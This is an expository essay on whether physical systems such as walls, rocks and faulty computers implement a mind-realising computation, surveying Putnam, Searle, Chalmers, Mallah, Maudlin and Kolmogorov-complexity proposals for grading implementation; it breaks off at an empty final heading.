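# Degrees of Implementation: Measuring How Far a Physical System Realises a Mind

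## Physical systems, computations and minds

A computation is an abstract set of states with rules for moving from one to the next. A physical system implements the computation when it carries out those rules. People usually talk about implementation as all or nothing, with a laptop either running a given program or not. If implementation can instead be partial, a degree of implementation measures how fully a system implements a computation. The idea matters most to people who think a mind is a computation. On their view, a system that only partly implements the computation may only partly have the mind, in some sense that still needs explaining.

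Someone might credit three different systems with the same mind. The first is a working computer running a very complex program, and we assume for argument's sake that running this program amounts to having a particular afternoon of human thought. The second, from Bostrom's philosophy paper *Quantity of experience* (2006), is a computer whose parts fail at random. Its AND-gates, which should output 1 only when both of their inputs are 1, follow that rule with 95% probability on any occasion and may otherwise pick an output at random. This computer nearly always departs from the program, but very rarely every gate happens to produce the right output from start to finish, and its history of states then matches the working computer's exactly.

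The last system is a wall. Its molecules move, and somebody compiles a codebook that pairs each arrangement of them, in turn, with the next state of the program. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, reports a similar claim by the philosopher John Searle, who held that his wall could be seen as implementing the word processor WordStar. By the same reasoning, a longer codebook would give the wall a mind.

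Intuitively, the three do not implement the program equally. But it is hard to say exactly what the wall lacks, and harder to say whether the lucky computer lacks a little of the same thing.

### Computationalism

Computationalism is the view that a system has a mind if it implements the right computation, whatever the system is made of. It is a narrower version of an older idea, functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causal role. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) compares mental states to hearts, since anything that pumps blood is a heart, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. Computationalists add that the roles that matter for minds are computational. A functionalist can reject this, for instance by holding that part of pain's role is to act on hormones, which data processing alone does not do. Chandaria and colleagues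 think computationalism is probably the dominant view among computer scientists.

The thesis of substrate independence has stronger and weaker versions. Bostrom assumes only that a powerful enough digital computer running a suitable program would have experiences, and leaves open whether this is necessarily true. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose a similar thesis and add that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

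Most purposes don't require an exact account of when a physical system implements a computation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a customer who buys a computer and receives a rock should ask for a refund, and the customer needs no theory to do so. Chalmers explains why minds are different by comparing them with digestion. A stomach implements some computation as it digests, but a desktop workstation could implement the same one without digesting anything, so the computation is irrelevant to whether the stomach digests. Computationalists claim that a system has a mind *in virtue of* implementing a computation. On this view, an account of which systems implement that computation is also an account of which systems have that mind and, if the mind is in pain, which systems are in pain.

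That is why triviality arguments, which conclude that on a loose definition almost every physical system implements every computation, are such a threat to computationalism. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, says that if a rock implements everything, then either rocks have minds much like ours or computationalism is false. The faulty computer raises a less extreme version of the same problem, because a computationalist who has dealt with the wall must still explain how reliable the gates have to be.

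Many people reject the premise. Among the early critics Chalmers lists, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that computation could never duplicate certain human abilities, while Searle argued that a system could duplicate them perfectly and still lack a mind. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) describe a biological view, held by Anil Seth and Evan Thompson among others, that ties consciousness to metabolism and to the way organisms maintain themselves. Lerchner goes further in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), arguing that computation is only a description. On his view, someone who already has experiences must first divide continuous physics into discrete symbols, so computation cannot be the source of experience.

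Others dispute how much the material matters. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel concede to Rosa Cao, Ned Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith that precisely humanlike consciousness probably needs something like human biology. But they argue that other kinds of consciousness can arise in very different materials, because it would be a strange coincidence if, of all the sophisticated species in the universe, only those built like us were conscious. Their argument does not assume that minds are computations. Anyone who sides with Searle or Lerchner may accept that computers implement computations to different degrees, but not that those degrees tell us anything about minds.

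### Automata and mappings

To ask whether a system implements a computation, we must first specify the computation precisely. The simplest kind is a finite-state automaton, which has a finite list of internal states, a finite list of inputs, and a rule for each pairing of state and input that determines the next state. Many versions also have outputs. For example, a push-button lamp has two states, Off and On, and two inputs, Press and Wait. Press switches Off to On and On to Off, while Wait leaves the state unchanged. These four rules fully define the automaton without any reference to electricity.

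A mapping is a rule that fixes which physical states stand for which states of the computation. Suppose the voltage on one wire of a circuit can lie anywhere between 0 and 5 volts. In one mapping, any voltage below 1 volt stands for Off and any voltage above 4 volts stands for On. The voltages in between, which the wire only passes through when switching between Off and On, stand for nothing. A closed button stands for Press and an open one for Wait. Many physical states share a single computational state, since 4.2 volts and 4.7 volts both stand for On.

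Chalmers's condition for implementation under a mapping *f* covers every rule of the automaton. If a rule takes state *S* and input *I* to state *S′*, then whenever the system is in a physical state *s* with *f(s) = S* and receives an input *i* with *f(i) = I*, this must reliably cause it to enter some physical state *s′* with *f(s′) = S′*. Any outputs must match too. For the lamp, there are four such transitions to check. One is whether pressing the button while the wire is at 0.3 volts makes the voltage settle above 4.

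The counterfactual condition requires that the system would also have followed the computation from states and inputs other than the actual ones, so it covers rules that the system never gets to use. If nobody presses the button all afternoon, the circuit's wire stays at 0.3 volts, and a dead wire might do the same. Only the circuit implements the automaton, because it would have followed the automaton's rules if someone had pressed the button.

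Without that condition, mappings are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun, which passes through temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, just like an automaton that flips its state at every step. The codebook for the wall is a longer mapping of the same kind.

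Some mappings are more arbitrary than others. Ma and Kanai use a transistor to separate what is conventional from what is not. Engineers choose the threshold at which a voltage counts as "high", and calling it "1" is a further convention. Whether that voltage opens the next gate depends on the device, and relabelling the voltage doesn't change that.

Under Chalmers's condition, a physical system either implements a given computation or does not, though it can implement several at once, as his own workstation did when it ran a text editor and a clock program. Two parts of the condition still allow for degrees. One is the word "reliably", since a gate can follow its rule 95% of the time, or 99%, or practically always. The other is the mapping, which must exist but can be as contrived as one likes. The obvious remedy is to allow only natural groupings of physical states, but Chalmers doubted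 that any objective line between natural and unnatural groupings could support this restriction. Even without such a line, it might be possible to rank mappings by how contrived they are. The lamp's mapping fits in a sentence, while the wall's codebook seems to need an entry for every moment of the afternoon.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity, or K, is the standard way to make that difference in length precise. The K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a chosen programming language, that outputs the object and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, stresses that K applies to an individual object, without assuming a population from which the object came. K therefore applies to a single mapping once someone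 has written it down.

A short program can print a string of 1,000 ones by looping 1,000 times. The number 1,000 takes ten bits to write in binary, and the rest of the loop is a fixed overhead that would be the same for a million ones. A string that records 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program contains the string itself and an instruction to print it. K is then about 1,000 bits, plus a little for the instruction and for marking where the string ends.

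The coin-toss string almost certainly has no hidden regularity, because short programs are too few to print most strings. There are fewer than 2^*m* programs shorter than *m* bits, and each prints at most one string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) use this in *Algorithmic Information Theory* to show that the share of strings of a given length that a program can shorten by more than *k* bits is less than 2^−*k*. For example, fewer than one in a million strings of 1,000 bits have a K below 980.

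K is the length of the shortest program that generates an object, however long that program runs and however intricate its output looks. A very short program may take longer than the age of the universe to finish. The Mandelbrot set, a fractal with endless fine detail, has a very low K because a simple rule generates it, as Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* explains. Isolating one small piece of the picture can take more bits than the whole, because the program must also specify where the piece is. This is awkward for mappings, because even a codebook with a trillion entries has a low K if a short program can generate them.

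There is an obvious worry about the chosen programming language. Some things are quicker to express in LISP and others in Java, so K looks like a fact about languages as much as about objects. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal languages, meaning languages in which one can write any program at all, there is a constant *C* such that, for every string *x*,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C.

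The constant *C* depends on the two languages and not on *x*. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this with a compiler, a LISP program that translates Java into LISP. Putting the compiler in front of the shortest Java program for *x* gives a LISP program for *x*, so K in LISP is at most K in Java plus the length of the compiler. A compiler in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, and *C* can be the length of the longer compiler.

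*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's supposition that estimates from different "reasonable" languages would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. The theorem itself does not guarantee this. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) warns that the constant *C* can be arbitrarily large, which makes K an unstable guide for short strings. A change of language could reverse the order of two mappings that differ by fifty bits, but no switch between ordinary languages will do so if they differ by billions.

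Someone determined to defend the claim about the wall could still invent a language in which a single command stands for the entire codebook, giving the codebook a tiny K. This doesn't violate the theorem, because a compiler from that language into LISP must be able to generate the codebook, which makes *C* larger. So K can rank mappings objectively only where their K values differ by much more than *C*, or where there is some independent reason to rule out such languages.

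K also has a practical defect, which is that no program can compute it for every string. Compression software gives an upper bound, but it is always possible that a better program would lower it. Finding a short mapping therefore shows that one exists, but failing to find one proves very little. These limits apply to everything built on K, including the universal distribution, which gives an object a weight of roughly 2 to the power of minus K.

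### What a degree of implementation is not

Several other things about a mind also come in degrees, and they are easy to confuse with one another. Bostrom and Shulman divide them into two lists. Their list of *quantities* of experience includes the number of copies, duration and "implementation robustness", the possibility that one system is a more unambiguous instance of a computation than another. Their list of *qualities* includes scope of awareness, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience and the intensity of a desire.

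Intelligence is a property of the computation, not of the hardware that runs it. A noughts and crosses program on a good laptop is about as fully implemented as a computation can be, but it has hardly any intelligence. A brilliant mathematician's mind, on a lucky run of the faulty computer, would prove its theorem correctly but score badly for reliability. Intelligence also does not settle whether a system has experience. Chandaria and colleagues treat the two as independent in principle, although they find that the features theorists look for in a conscious system overlap heavily with those that general intelligence needs.

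Degree of consciousness is most likely to be confused with vividness, because the phrase suggests a dimmer light. Bostrom considers calling what varies between the working computer and the faulty one "intensity", but warns that the word is misleading. On the lucky run, the faulty computer goes through every state that the working one does, including whatever states make a pain sharp or dull. If there is less pain, there is a smaller quantity of the same pain, which is how Bostrom arrives at fractional numbers of minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* allows for the same distinction when it asks whether pains of a fixed intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness, which would be a confused question if the two were the same.

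Moral status is a separate matter. Bostrom and Shulman adopt a definition on which a being has moral status if it or its interests matter morally, to some degree, for its own sake. People who rank humans above mice are usually comparing kinds of being by their capacities. The working computer and the faulty one run the same mind, so they would rank equally on that basis. Perhaps a badly implemented mind should still count for less, but that is a substantive ethical claim that needs its own argument. Bostrom and Shulman also mention a kind of robustness that does affect moral status in the philosopher Shelly Kagan's theory, namely how close the process that created a being came to creating one with more typical faculties. This robustness concerns the being's origins, not how well a program is implemented.

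Degree of implementation also differs from confidence that a system is conscious. Chandaria and colleagues built a model that turns evidence and theoretical commitments into a probability that a system is conscious. For current large language models, the probability ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions used. A probability of 0.8 would mean that consciousness is likely, not that four-fifths of a mind is present. A language model on working chips implements its computation very reliably, and the doubt is about whether that computation is the right sort. In the faulty computer, the gates would still follow their rule only 95% of the time even if one granted that the program is a mind, knew every fact about the circuits, and had no uncertainty left.

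## Why loose definitions let a wall implement any mind

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that there is always a codebook that pairs a wall's molecular arrangements with the states of a program. He concluded that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, so the claim covers walls, rocks and nearly everything else. Chalmers reconstructs Putnam's proof.

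### Putnam's proof

The proof needs the physical premise that an open system is never in exactly the same total state twice. A total state describes the system in perfect detail. Putnam argues that the premise holds because radiation from some natural clock always reaches the system, so some detail of it is always new.

Suppose the system is a rock, and we watch it from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam groups the total states the rock passes through in the first minute into a set, *s₁*, those from the second minute into *s₂*, and so on up to *s₇*. Because no total state recurs, the sets do not overlap, and the rock moves through them in order.

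Next we pick an automaton. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and always switches from one to the other, so over seven steps it runs through ABABABA. He defines A as being in *s₁* or *s₃* or *s₅* or *s₇*, and B as being in *s₂* or *s₄* or *s₆*. Under that mapping the rock runs through ABABABA as well. An automaton that cycles through three states, P, Q and R, only needs a different grouping of the same seven sets:

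| Minute starting | Rock | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *s₁* | A | P |
| 12:01 | *s₂* | B | Q |
| 12:02 | *s₃* | A | R |
| 12:03 | *s₄* | B | P |
| 12:04 | *s₅* | A | Q |
| 12:05 | *s₆* | B | R |
| 12:06 | *s₇* | A | P |

To represent an afternoon of human thought, we would divide the afternoon into as many intervals as the program has steps. The rock does the same thing whichever column we choose.

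Some critics objected that Putnam's states change their meaning as time passes. Chalmers thinks this misreads the proof, because Putnam uses clock times only to pick out sets of physical states. If the rock somehow returned to *s₃* at midnight, it would be in state A again.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle asserted without proof that his wall runs WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He also asserted that a big enough wall would match any program. He admitted that a tighter definition of computation, perhaps one that mentions the causal relations among a program's states, could probably block this result. But he thought a deeper problem would remain, because 0s and 1s, unlike mass, are not physical features of an object and are there only because somebody treats certain physical states as 0s and 1s.

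Chalmers partly agrees with this, since an observer can choose which of a system's several automata to talk about. But the observer does not decide whether the system implements that automaton. This answer works only if the conditions for implementation are strict enough to exclude the rock.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers answers the proof by requiring that a system's transitions be reliable. He compares a reliable transition to a law of gravity. If bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, nobody would call this attraction a law.

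The rock fails this test even for the transitions it actually makes. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the vibration might have pushed the rock into a physical state that isn't in the codebook. Putnam argued that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but he took the outside influences on the rock during that next minute as given. Chalmers thinks this is cheating, because one could just as well stipulate the rock's next state directly and then call it inevitable.

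The rock also fails the counterfactual condition. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, and rules that take C to D and D to C. The run ABABABA never visits C or D, so the codebook has no entries for them. Putnam has matched only one *trace* of the automaton, the sequence of states it goes through on a single run.

Chalmers then shows that adding just two parts to the rock, a clock and a dial, repairs the proof. The clock is any part that reliably steps through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is any part that stays in whichever position someone puts it. While the dial is at 1, successive clock readings stand for A, B, A, B and so on. While it is at 2, they stand for C, D, C, D. The dial is at 1, but if someone had turned it to 2, the system would have gone through C and D exactly as the rules require. Every transition is now reliable, and every rule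 corresponds to something physical. An automaton with more unvisited states just needs more dial positions. The clock must never run out of readings, but Chalmers doesn't think an endless supply is unrealistic in a continuous system.

He also thinks that most physical systems probably contain a clock and a dial, and that marks on a rock can serve as the dial. So Putnam's theorem still holds almost unchanged, which is a problem for a computationalist who adds no further requirements for implementation.

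Chalmers attributes the problem to the use of automata without inputs. Each state of such an automaton has only one possible successor, so the automaton goes through a fixed sequence of states that ends in a loop. A wind-up toy or a videotape of somebody's life could go through such a sequence. Chalmers holds that a mind must be able to enter different states depending on what happens to it. Even a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed meets this condition. Signals rarely reach this person's visual cortex, but if one did, the person's state would change in many ways.

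Adding inputs rules out the clock, which moves on in the same way whatever the input is, but a system that records everything it has received still qualifies. Each possible history of inputs leaves such a system in a different physical state, so a codebook can list the state the automaton would have reached after each history. The system must also produce the right outputs, which rules out nearly all rocks. But imagine one machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the prime-tester. Likewise, two people who behaved alike would have the same mind as long as each carried a video camera and a dial. Chalmers finds such results counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid them for automata of this kind.

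### States with separate parts

He responds by requiring more structure inside each state. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, a state is a list of separate values, such as [1, 0, 1], and the rules specify how each value depends on the previous list and on any inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if each place in the list corresponds to its own region of the system.

This makes a codebook much harder to write. Each region has to stand for the same value whatever the other regions are doing, and the system has to behave correctly from every combination of values. Twenty parts with two values each give more than a million combinations. Keeping a record of the inputs in every region no longer works. The automaton's rules usually make the first part's next value depend on the second and third parts, but the first region adds the latest input to its record whatever those regions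 contain.

One trick still works, which is to have every region copy the complete contents of all the regions at every step. Each region's physical state then records the whole history, and a codebook can again supply the right answer. With three regions, each record triples in length at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. Chalmers concludes that no system of this kind could run anything like a mind for even a second before outgrowing the universe. He also thinks that such a system would not really be implementing the computation. He suggests that perhaps a single uniform mechanism should underlie each rule, but he leaves the details open.

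A system need not be astronomically large to count falsely as implementing a computation. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* gives a small counterexample. Three weights of 1, 2 and 4 grams sit beside a weighing scale, and each stands for one digit of a binary number, with 1 meaning that the weight is on the scale. The number 101 in binary is five, and the pointer settles at 5 grams. A codebook then says that the pointer positions 2, 3, 5 and 7 mean "prime" and the others mean "not prime". Each weight has its own place on the scale, and any combination of weights would give the right answer, so the scale passes Chalmers's test as a prime-checker. But the scale only added up the weights, and whoever wrote the codebook did the prime-checking. With eight weights and a suitable choice of which digit the absence of each weight stands for, even an empty scale counts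 as computing that seventeen is prime.

Mallah's remedy is to restrict the information a physical part may carry. A part's physical state must reveal no more about the earlier values that produced it than its present value in the computation does. The scale's pointer breaks this rule. Its value in the computation is just "prime", which is true of four different numbers, but its physical position, 5 grams, reveals all three digits. In a real prime-checking circuit, the output wire would be at the same high voltage for five and for seven, so the voltage would reveal only that the number is prime.

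Under a companion rule, the physical variables behind one part must not reveal the values of other parts at the same moment. Without this rule, someone could read a single quantity that varies from 0 to 7 as three independent binary digits. Together the rules also exclude the clock and dial, because the clock reading and dial position determine every past and present value.

Read literally, these rules might also exclude ordinary computers, because the exact voltage on an output wire could carry faint traces of the inputs. Mallah therefore groups physical values into ranges that don't overlap, such as "above 4 volts", and applies the rules to the ranges. The rules still exclude the scale, because positions 5 and 7 have 6 between them and so fall into separate ranges, which means the pointer still reveals too much.

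### Deleting the branches that never run

All of these conditions depend on what a system would have done in circumstances that did not arise. To see why this bothers people, suppose a program does one thing if the camera shows red and another if it shows green, and the camera shows red throughout the run. If we delete the code for green, the computer performs the same operations as before, but it no longer implements the same automaton. If the original program had an experience of red, it is hard to believe that deleting unused code could remove that experience.

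Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, imagines a robot that looks at a red square and, we assume, experiences bright red because of the program it runs. At each point where the program could have branched, Bishop deletes the branch it doesn't take. After enough deletions, the robot can go through only a single sequence of states. Either its experience changed at some deletion, which would mean that code that never ran had been affecting it, or it still experiences bright red. Bishop thinks only the second is credible. But under Putnam's mapping, any open system goes through that same sequence of states, so if the robot has experiences after the deletions, so does a rock.

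Chalmers objected that the clockwork robot isn't sensitive to its input. Bishop replied by imagining a fault in the original robot that leaves a picture of a red square permanently in the memory behind its camera. This robot would report red whatever was in front of it, yet its program is running normally, and Bishop sees no reason for its experience to change. The example doesn't fully answer the objection, because the faulty robot has lost only its sensitivity to the outside world. Its program would still respond differently if the picture in memory were different. Chalmers can therefore agree that the robot has experiences, like his example of a blind, deaf and paralysed person. The deletions also remove the program's sensitivity to what is in memory.

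Bishop's step from the clockwork robot to the rock is also too quick. A program with no branches left can still add two numbers in memory, and would have produced a different sum from different numbers, so it keeps much of the structure that a combinatorial-state automaton requires. Reducing the robot to something as simple as a rock with a clock in it would also require replacing every component with one that outputs a preset series of signals, and by then it is much less obvious that nothing important has been lost.

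In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), Maudlin approaches the same problem from the other direction, by adding idle machinery. He starts with a clockwork computer called Klara, which runs a program that supposedly produces a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. For one starting arrangement, we can work out beforehand which troughs Klara will fill or empty. An arm with a hose could then travel along the row and make the same changes in the same order. The arm would do this whatever the troughs contained, so nobody would say it was computing anything interesting.

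To supply what the arm lacks, Maudlin puts a float in each trough and chains it to a spare copy of Klara, which a block of wood has jammed at the corresponding step of the program. If the water level in any trough differed from the expected one, the float would move, the chain would pull out the block, and that copy of Klara would take over. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. It would respond correctly to any arrangement of the troughs, so it fully meets the counterfactual condition. On the actual run, however, the floats don't move and only the arm does any work.

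Finally, Maudlin imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the gears of each spare copy, where it touches nothing. If the floats released a copy, it would now jam. Olympia no longer meets the counterfactual condition, so a computationalist has to say that her toothache has gone, even though every physical event in the run is the same as before. Maudlin finds this incredible because he holds that an experience depends only on the physical activity at the time. He makes the same point with two recordings of someone's brain that match neuron for neuron, even though a connection that played no part in either was cut after the first. We would surely infer that the person had the same experience both times.

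Maudlin concludes that running a program can't be enough for consciousness, though it might still be necessary. Unlike Bishop, he is not trying to show that rocks have minds, and he explicitly bars Putnam's sort of trick from his construction. His argument even presupposes that counterfactual restrictions keep out trivial implementations, as Klein notes in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* (2018).

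Computationalists can reject his premise about activity, as Mallah does. Mallah points out that an idle component still obeys the laws of physics, which gives it the kind of "if-then" properties that computationalists care about. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade few people who found the piece of metal troubling.

Other replies try to keep the idle machinery out of the computation. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, accuses Maudlin of confusing an algorithm for computing a function with the computations that actually take place. Klein, in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, proposes a theory of implementation based on dispositions, which is meant to let computation depend on a system's activity, as consciousness seems to. Mallah has a version of this strategy too. An electrical computer that would blow a fuse on any unexpected input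 implements a slightly different computation from a normal computer, one that halts in those cases, but Mallah thinks the two computations may be closely enough related to support the same experience. The program with the green branch deleted could be treated in the same way.

Mallah imagines a row of switches that happens to show the right answer to a hard problem for the one input it actually has. For any other input, the answer would be right only if a man called Bob reset the switches, but Bob will not do so. This should not count as closely related to solving the problem. But a long series of deletions leads from the full program to something not much better than the switches, and Mallah gives no rule for when the result stops being closely related to solving the problem.

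Mallah argues that a mind can lose experience without noticing. He imagines removing someone's brain a piece at a time while, by extreme luck, the remaining part keeps receiving exactly the signals the missing pieces would have sent. That part behaves as it would have in the whole brain, so the person can never make a mental note that anything is wrong. Yet by the end almost no brain is left, so the experience must have dwindled along the way. In the same way, the robot's experience might fade as Bishop deletes its branches, even while the robot goes on reporting bright red.

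This shows that fading is possible, but not that deleting unused code would cause it, because the missing pieces of brain had been active, whereas the code for green never ran. Mallah accepts that the reply also requires giving up an argument computationalists often make, that replacing neurons one by one with silicon chips would leave experience unchanged because the person would notice nothing.

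### What a yes-or-no test leaves open

Even if Chalmers's and Mallah's conditions exclude every rock and weighing scale, they still allow a great many mappings and treat them all alike. Suppose a warehouse holds millions of relays wired together at random, and a few hundred of them, scattered across the building, happen to form a circuit that adds numbers, provided a closed relay stands for 1 in some places and 0 in others. The circuit is reliable, would give the right sum for any input, and has separate parts. By a yes-or-no test, it implements addition just as a pocket calculator does, though the calculator's mapping looks much more natural. One might say that the warehouse adder is just as real and only harder to find, or that it is less of an adder because it is so hard to find.

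A yes-or-no test also assumes the automaton is already specified, but a brain does not come with a list of its states and rules. In the talk *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), Godfrey-Smith argues that nothing made of different materials could be a perfect functional duplicate of a brain, only similar to some degree. If a process takes a millisecond longer in silicon, for example, the silicon does something slightly different. Chalmers has answered that neurons are noisy, so a copy that stays within their normal range of variation is as good as the original. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change as they work, so small differences can build up. His point concerns how closely two systems resemble each other, while the warehouse case concerns how naturally one system fits a given computation.

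One response, associated with Godfrey-Smith's earlier paper, *Triviality arguments against functionalism* (2009), is to accept a gradient from less natural to more natural realisations. Putnam's rock would be near the less natural end, the calculator near the more natural end, and the warehouse somewhere in between. A gradient doesn't need a sharp line between natural and unnatural groupings of physical states, so it avoids Chalmers's doubt about whether there is one. But it does need an objective way to tell which of two mappings is more natural, or the ranking will depend on the observer, as Searle said it would. One candidate measure is the length of the shortest description of the mapping.

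## Grading implementation by how short the mapping is

The idea of ranking mappings by their Kolmogorov complexity goes back at least to 1999, when people debated it on internet mailing lists. Hal Finney (1999), in *Computability of consciousness*, listed three claims that each seem true but cannot all be true: that whether a system is running a given program is a matter of interpretation, that running the right program is enough to create any conscious being, and that whether a given conscious being exists is an objective matter.

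Finney was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had stopped believing that running a program could create a mind. Finney preferred to reject the claim about interpretation. Finding Albert Einstein's mind in a sofa takes an elaborate mapping from physical events to the elements of his consciousness, while finding it in his brain takes a much simpler one. K expresses the complexity of each mapping as a number. Finney noted that these numbers would only measure how forced each reading is, without dividing systems into those that have Einstein's mind and those that don't. That leaves some fuzziness about which minds exist, though he thought it would at least be objective.

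By July of that year Mallah had a proposal of this kind, which Finney describes in *Re: implementations* (1999). It relied on the "Simplest Mapping Algorithm", the shortest program that picks out whatever in the physical system stands for each part of the computation's state. Chalmers had tied each part to its own region of space, and Finney objected that this would imply that people aren't conscious, because they move around. A program can follow a neuron as it grows or shifts. Mallah replied, in a post also titled *Re: implementations* (1999), that Chalmers could let the regions move too. Even then, Chalmers's rule would exclude a computer whose parts passed through one another.

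Mallah later gave up on K. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (Mallah, 2007) instead relies on restrictions that a mapping either meets or fails, and it does not rank the mappings that meet them. Finney (2001), in *Re: new paper on computationalism*, had already complained that physical rules of this sort look ad hoc, as if chosen to give the answers we want. He had made the same accusation against K two years earlier, because we choose the programming language.

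### Harder to find, less measure

Paul Almond, a former programmer and computing teacher, developed a more radical view in a series of essays. He defended it in the comments under *Taking Occam Seriously* (2009), a forum post by steven0461. Almond accepts that every mapping, however contrived, picks out a real mind. In his view, a long mapping reduces the mind's *measure*, its weight in a distribution over all minds.

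Almond's reason is that only a small proportion of the programs one could apply to a system will find a mind that is hard to find. Suppose we feed random bits to a machine that reads a program from the front of the string and ignores the rest. One string in 2^200 begins with any given 200-bit program, and a program ten bits longer turns up 1,024 times less often. A mind's measure therefore halves with each extra bit in the mapping, as in the universal distribution.

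A mind would not notice having less measure. Almond imagines a mind in a simulated world that gradually encrypts itself, so that each step makes the mind slightly harder to detect. No step would be a natural point to say that the mind has ceased to exist. If we called it a partial mind, it would be hard to say what being partial is like for the mind itself.

Almond adds a test involving a bet. You know that you are in one of two simulations and are about to open a box, which holds a red ball in one simulation and a blue ball in the other. Somebody repeatedly makes the blue simulation a little harder to find, each time asking how strongly you expect to see blue. If you rule out blue completely at some step, the choice of step looks arbitrary. If you only find blue less and less likely, you have accepted Almond's view.

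A third answer is to keep saying 50/50 however deep the encryption gets. Almond thinks this is incoherent, because two real situations are never exactly equally easy to find, so 50/50 would never strictly be right. But someone who thinks ease of finding doesn't affect the odds can ignore these differences. The test shows only that ease of finding should matter gradually if it matters at all.

Another commenter, loqi, asked who is supposed to find the mind. If the mind gives its encryption key to a few friends, they can find the mind easily and nobody else can. K settles this, in a way, because the key is part of the mapping. A 256-bit key adds about 256 bits, plus the decryption routine, no matter who holds it. Encrypting a mind with a code that nobody could break in the lifetime of the universe might therefore add very few bits to the mapping.

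### Three mappings of one run

In the same thread, Silas Barta suggested a simpler way to tell a computer from a wall. The motion of the wall's molecules doesn't depend on the program, so Barta argued that the mapping must keep growing to go on matching them to it. The mapping for a computer stays the same size while the computer runs. By this reasoning, the real algorithm is in the growing mapping rather than in the wall, whose motion is just noise.

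To test this, suppose that a program runs a mind together with a simulated world for it to live in, so that it needs no input from outside. The program and its starting data come to just under 10,000 bits, and each state it goes through is a list of 1,000 bits. A real mind would need vastly more, but small numbers make the comparison easier to follow. Here are three mappings:

- **The voltage rule** applies to a working computer. At each tick, it reads certain memory cells in order and counts a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. It takes 200 bits to write.
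- **The list** applies to a wall. For each step in turn, it gives the state that the wall's arrangement at that moment stands for, which takes 1,000 bits per step.
- **The clock rule** also applies to a wall, provided that something in it serves as a clock. It contains the program. It reads the clock to find how many steps have gone by, runs the program for that many steps and reports the resulting state. It takes 10,000 bits.

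| Steps in the run | Voltage rule | List, written out | Clock rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 bits | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 10 | 200 bits | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 200 bits | 1 million bits | 10,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 200 bits | 1 billion bits | 10,000 bits |

Barta is right about the list, but K depends on the shortest mapping, and after ten steps that is the clock rule. From then on the wall's mapping doesn't need to grow at all. For any system that contains a clock,

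K(shortest mapping) ≤ K(program) + *c*,

where *c* covers the instructions for reading the clock and running the program. The penalty on a joke interpretation therefore has a ceiling, which is roughly the length of the mind's own program. In the example the wall's mapping is 9,800 bits longer than the computer's, so its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^9,800, or about 10^2,950. That is a huge penalty, but it is no larger for a lifetime of experience than for ten steps.

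The clock contributes very little here, and a mapping that counted its own steps would not need it. Almond accepts this consequence and holds that an interpretation applied to no data still describes an object, and that the object exists.

The ceiling is higher for a mind that receives input. If it watches a real sunset, the clock rule must also contain a record of everything that reaches its eyes, and this record grows the longer the mind runs. But one can count whatever supplies the input as part of the system. Finney makes this point with *The Matrix*, in which people live in a world simulated by a computer. A person and the simulated world together need no input, so the ceiling is the length of a program for both.

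The clock rule as it stands fails the counterfactual condition, since the clock would tick in the same way whatever state the program was meant to be in. Chalmers's dial fixes this by letting the mapping read the starting state from the dial, which makes the mapping a few bits longer. Mallah rules out a subtler trick that uses a clock counting through every binary number of a certain length. Such a clock eventually reaches every state from every other, so a mapping could make it appear to follow any rules by reading it at the right moments. Those moments depend on the clock's starting state, however, and Mallah does not let a mapping use that information.

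Rules like this exclude the clock entirely, whereas K only gives it a poor grade. Finney liked Mallah's suggestion of asking when one computation simulates another, because it leaves out physics. If a clock implements every program, then a program that only counts must simulate every program, so a good reason to reject the second claim would help to reject the first. One such reason is that the counting program supplies only a number, while the 10,000 bits of the mapping supply everything else in the supposed simulation.

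### When the mapping is as long as the program

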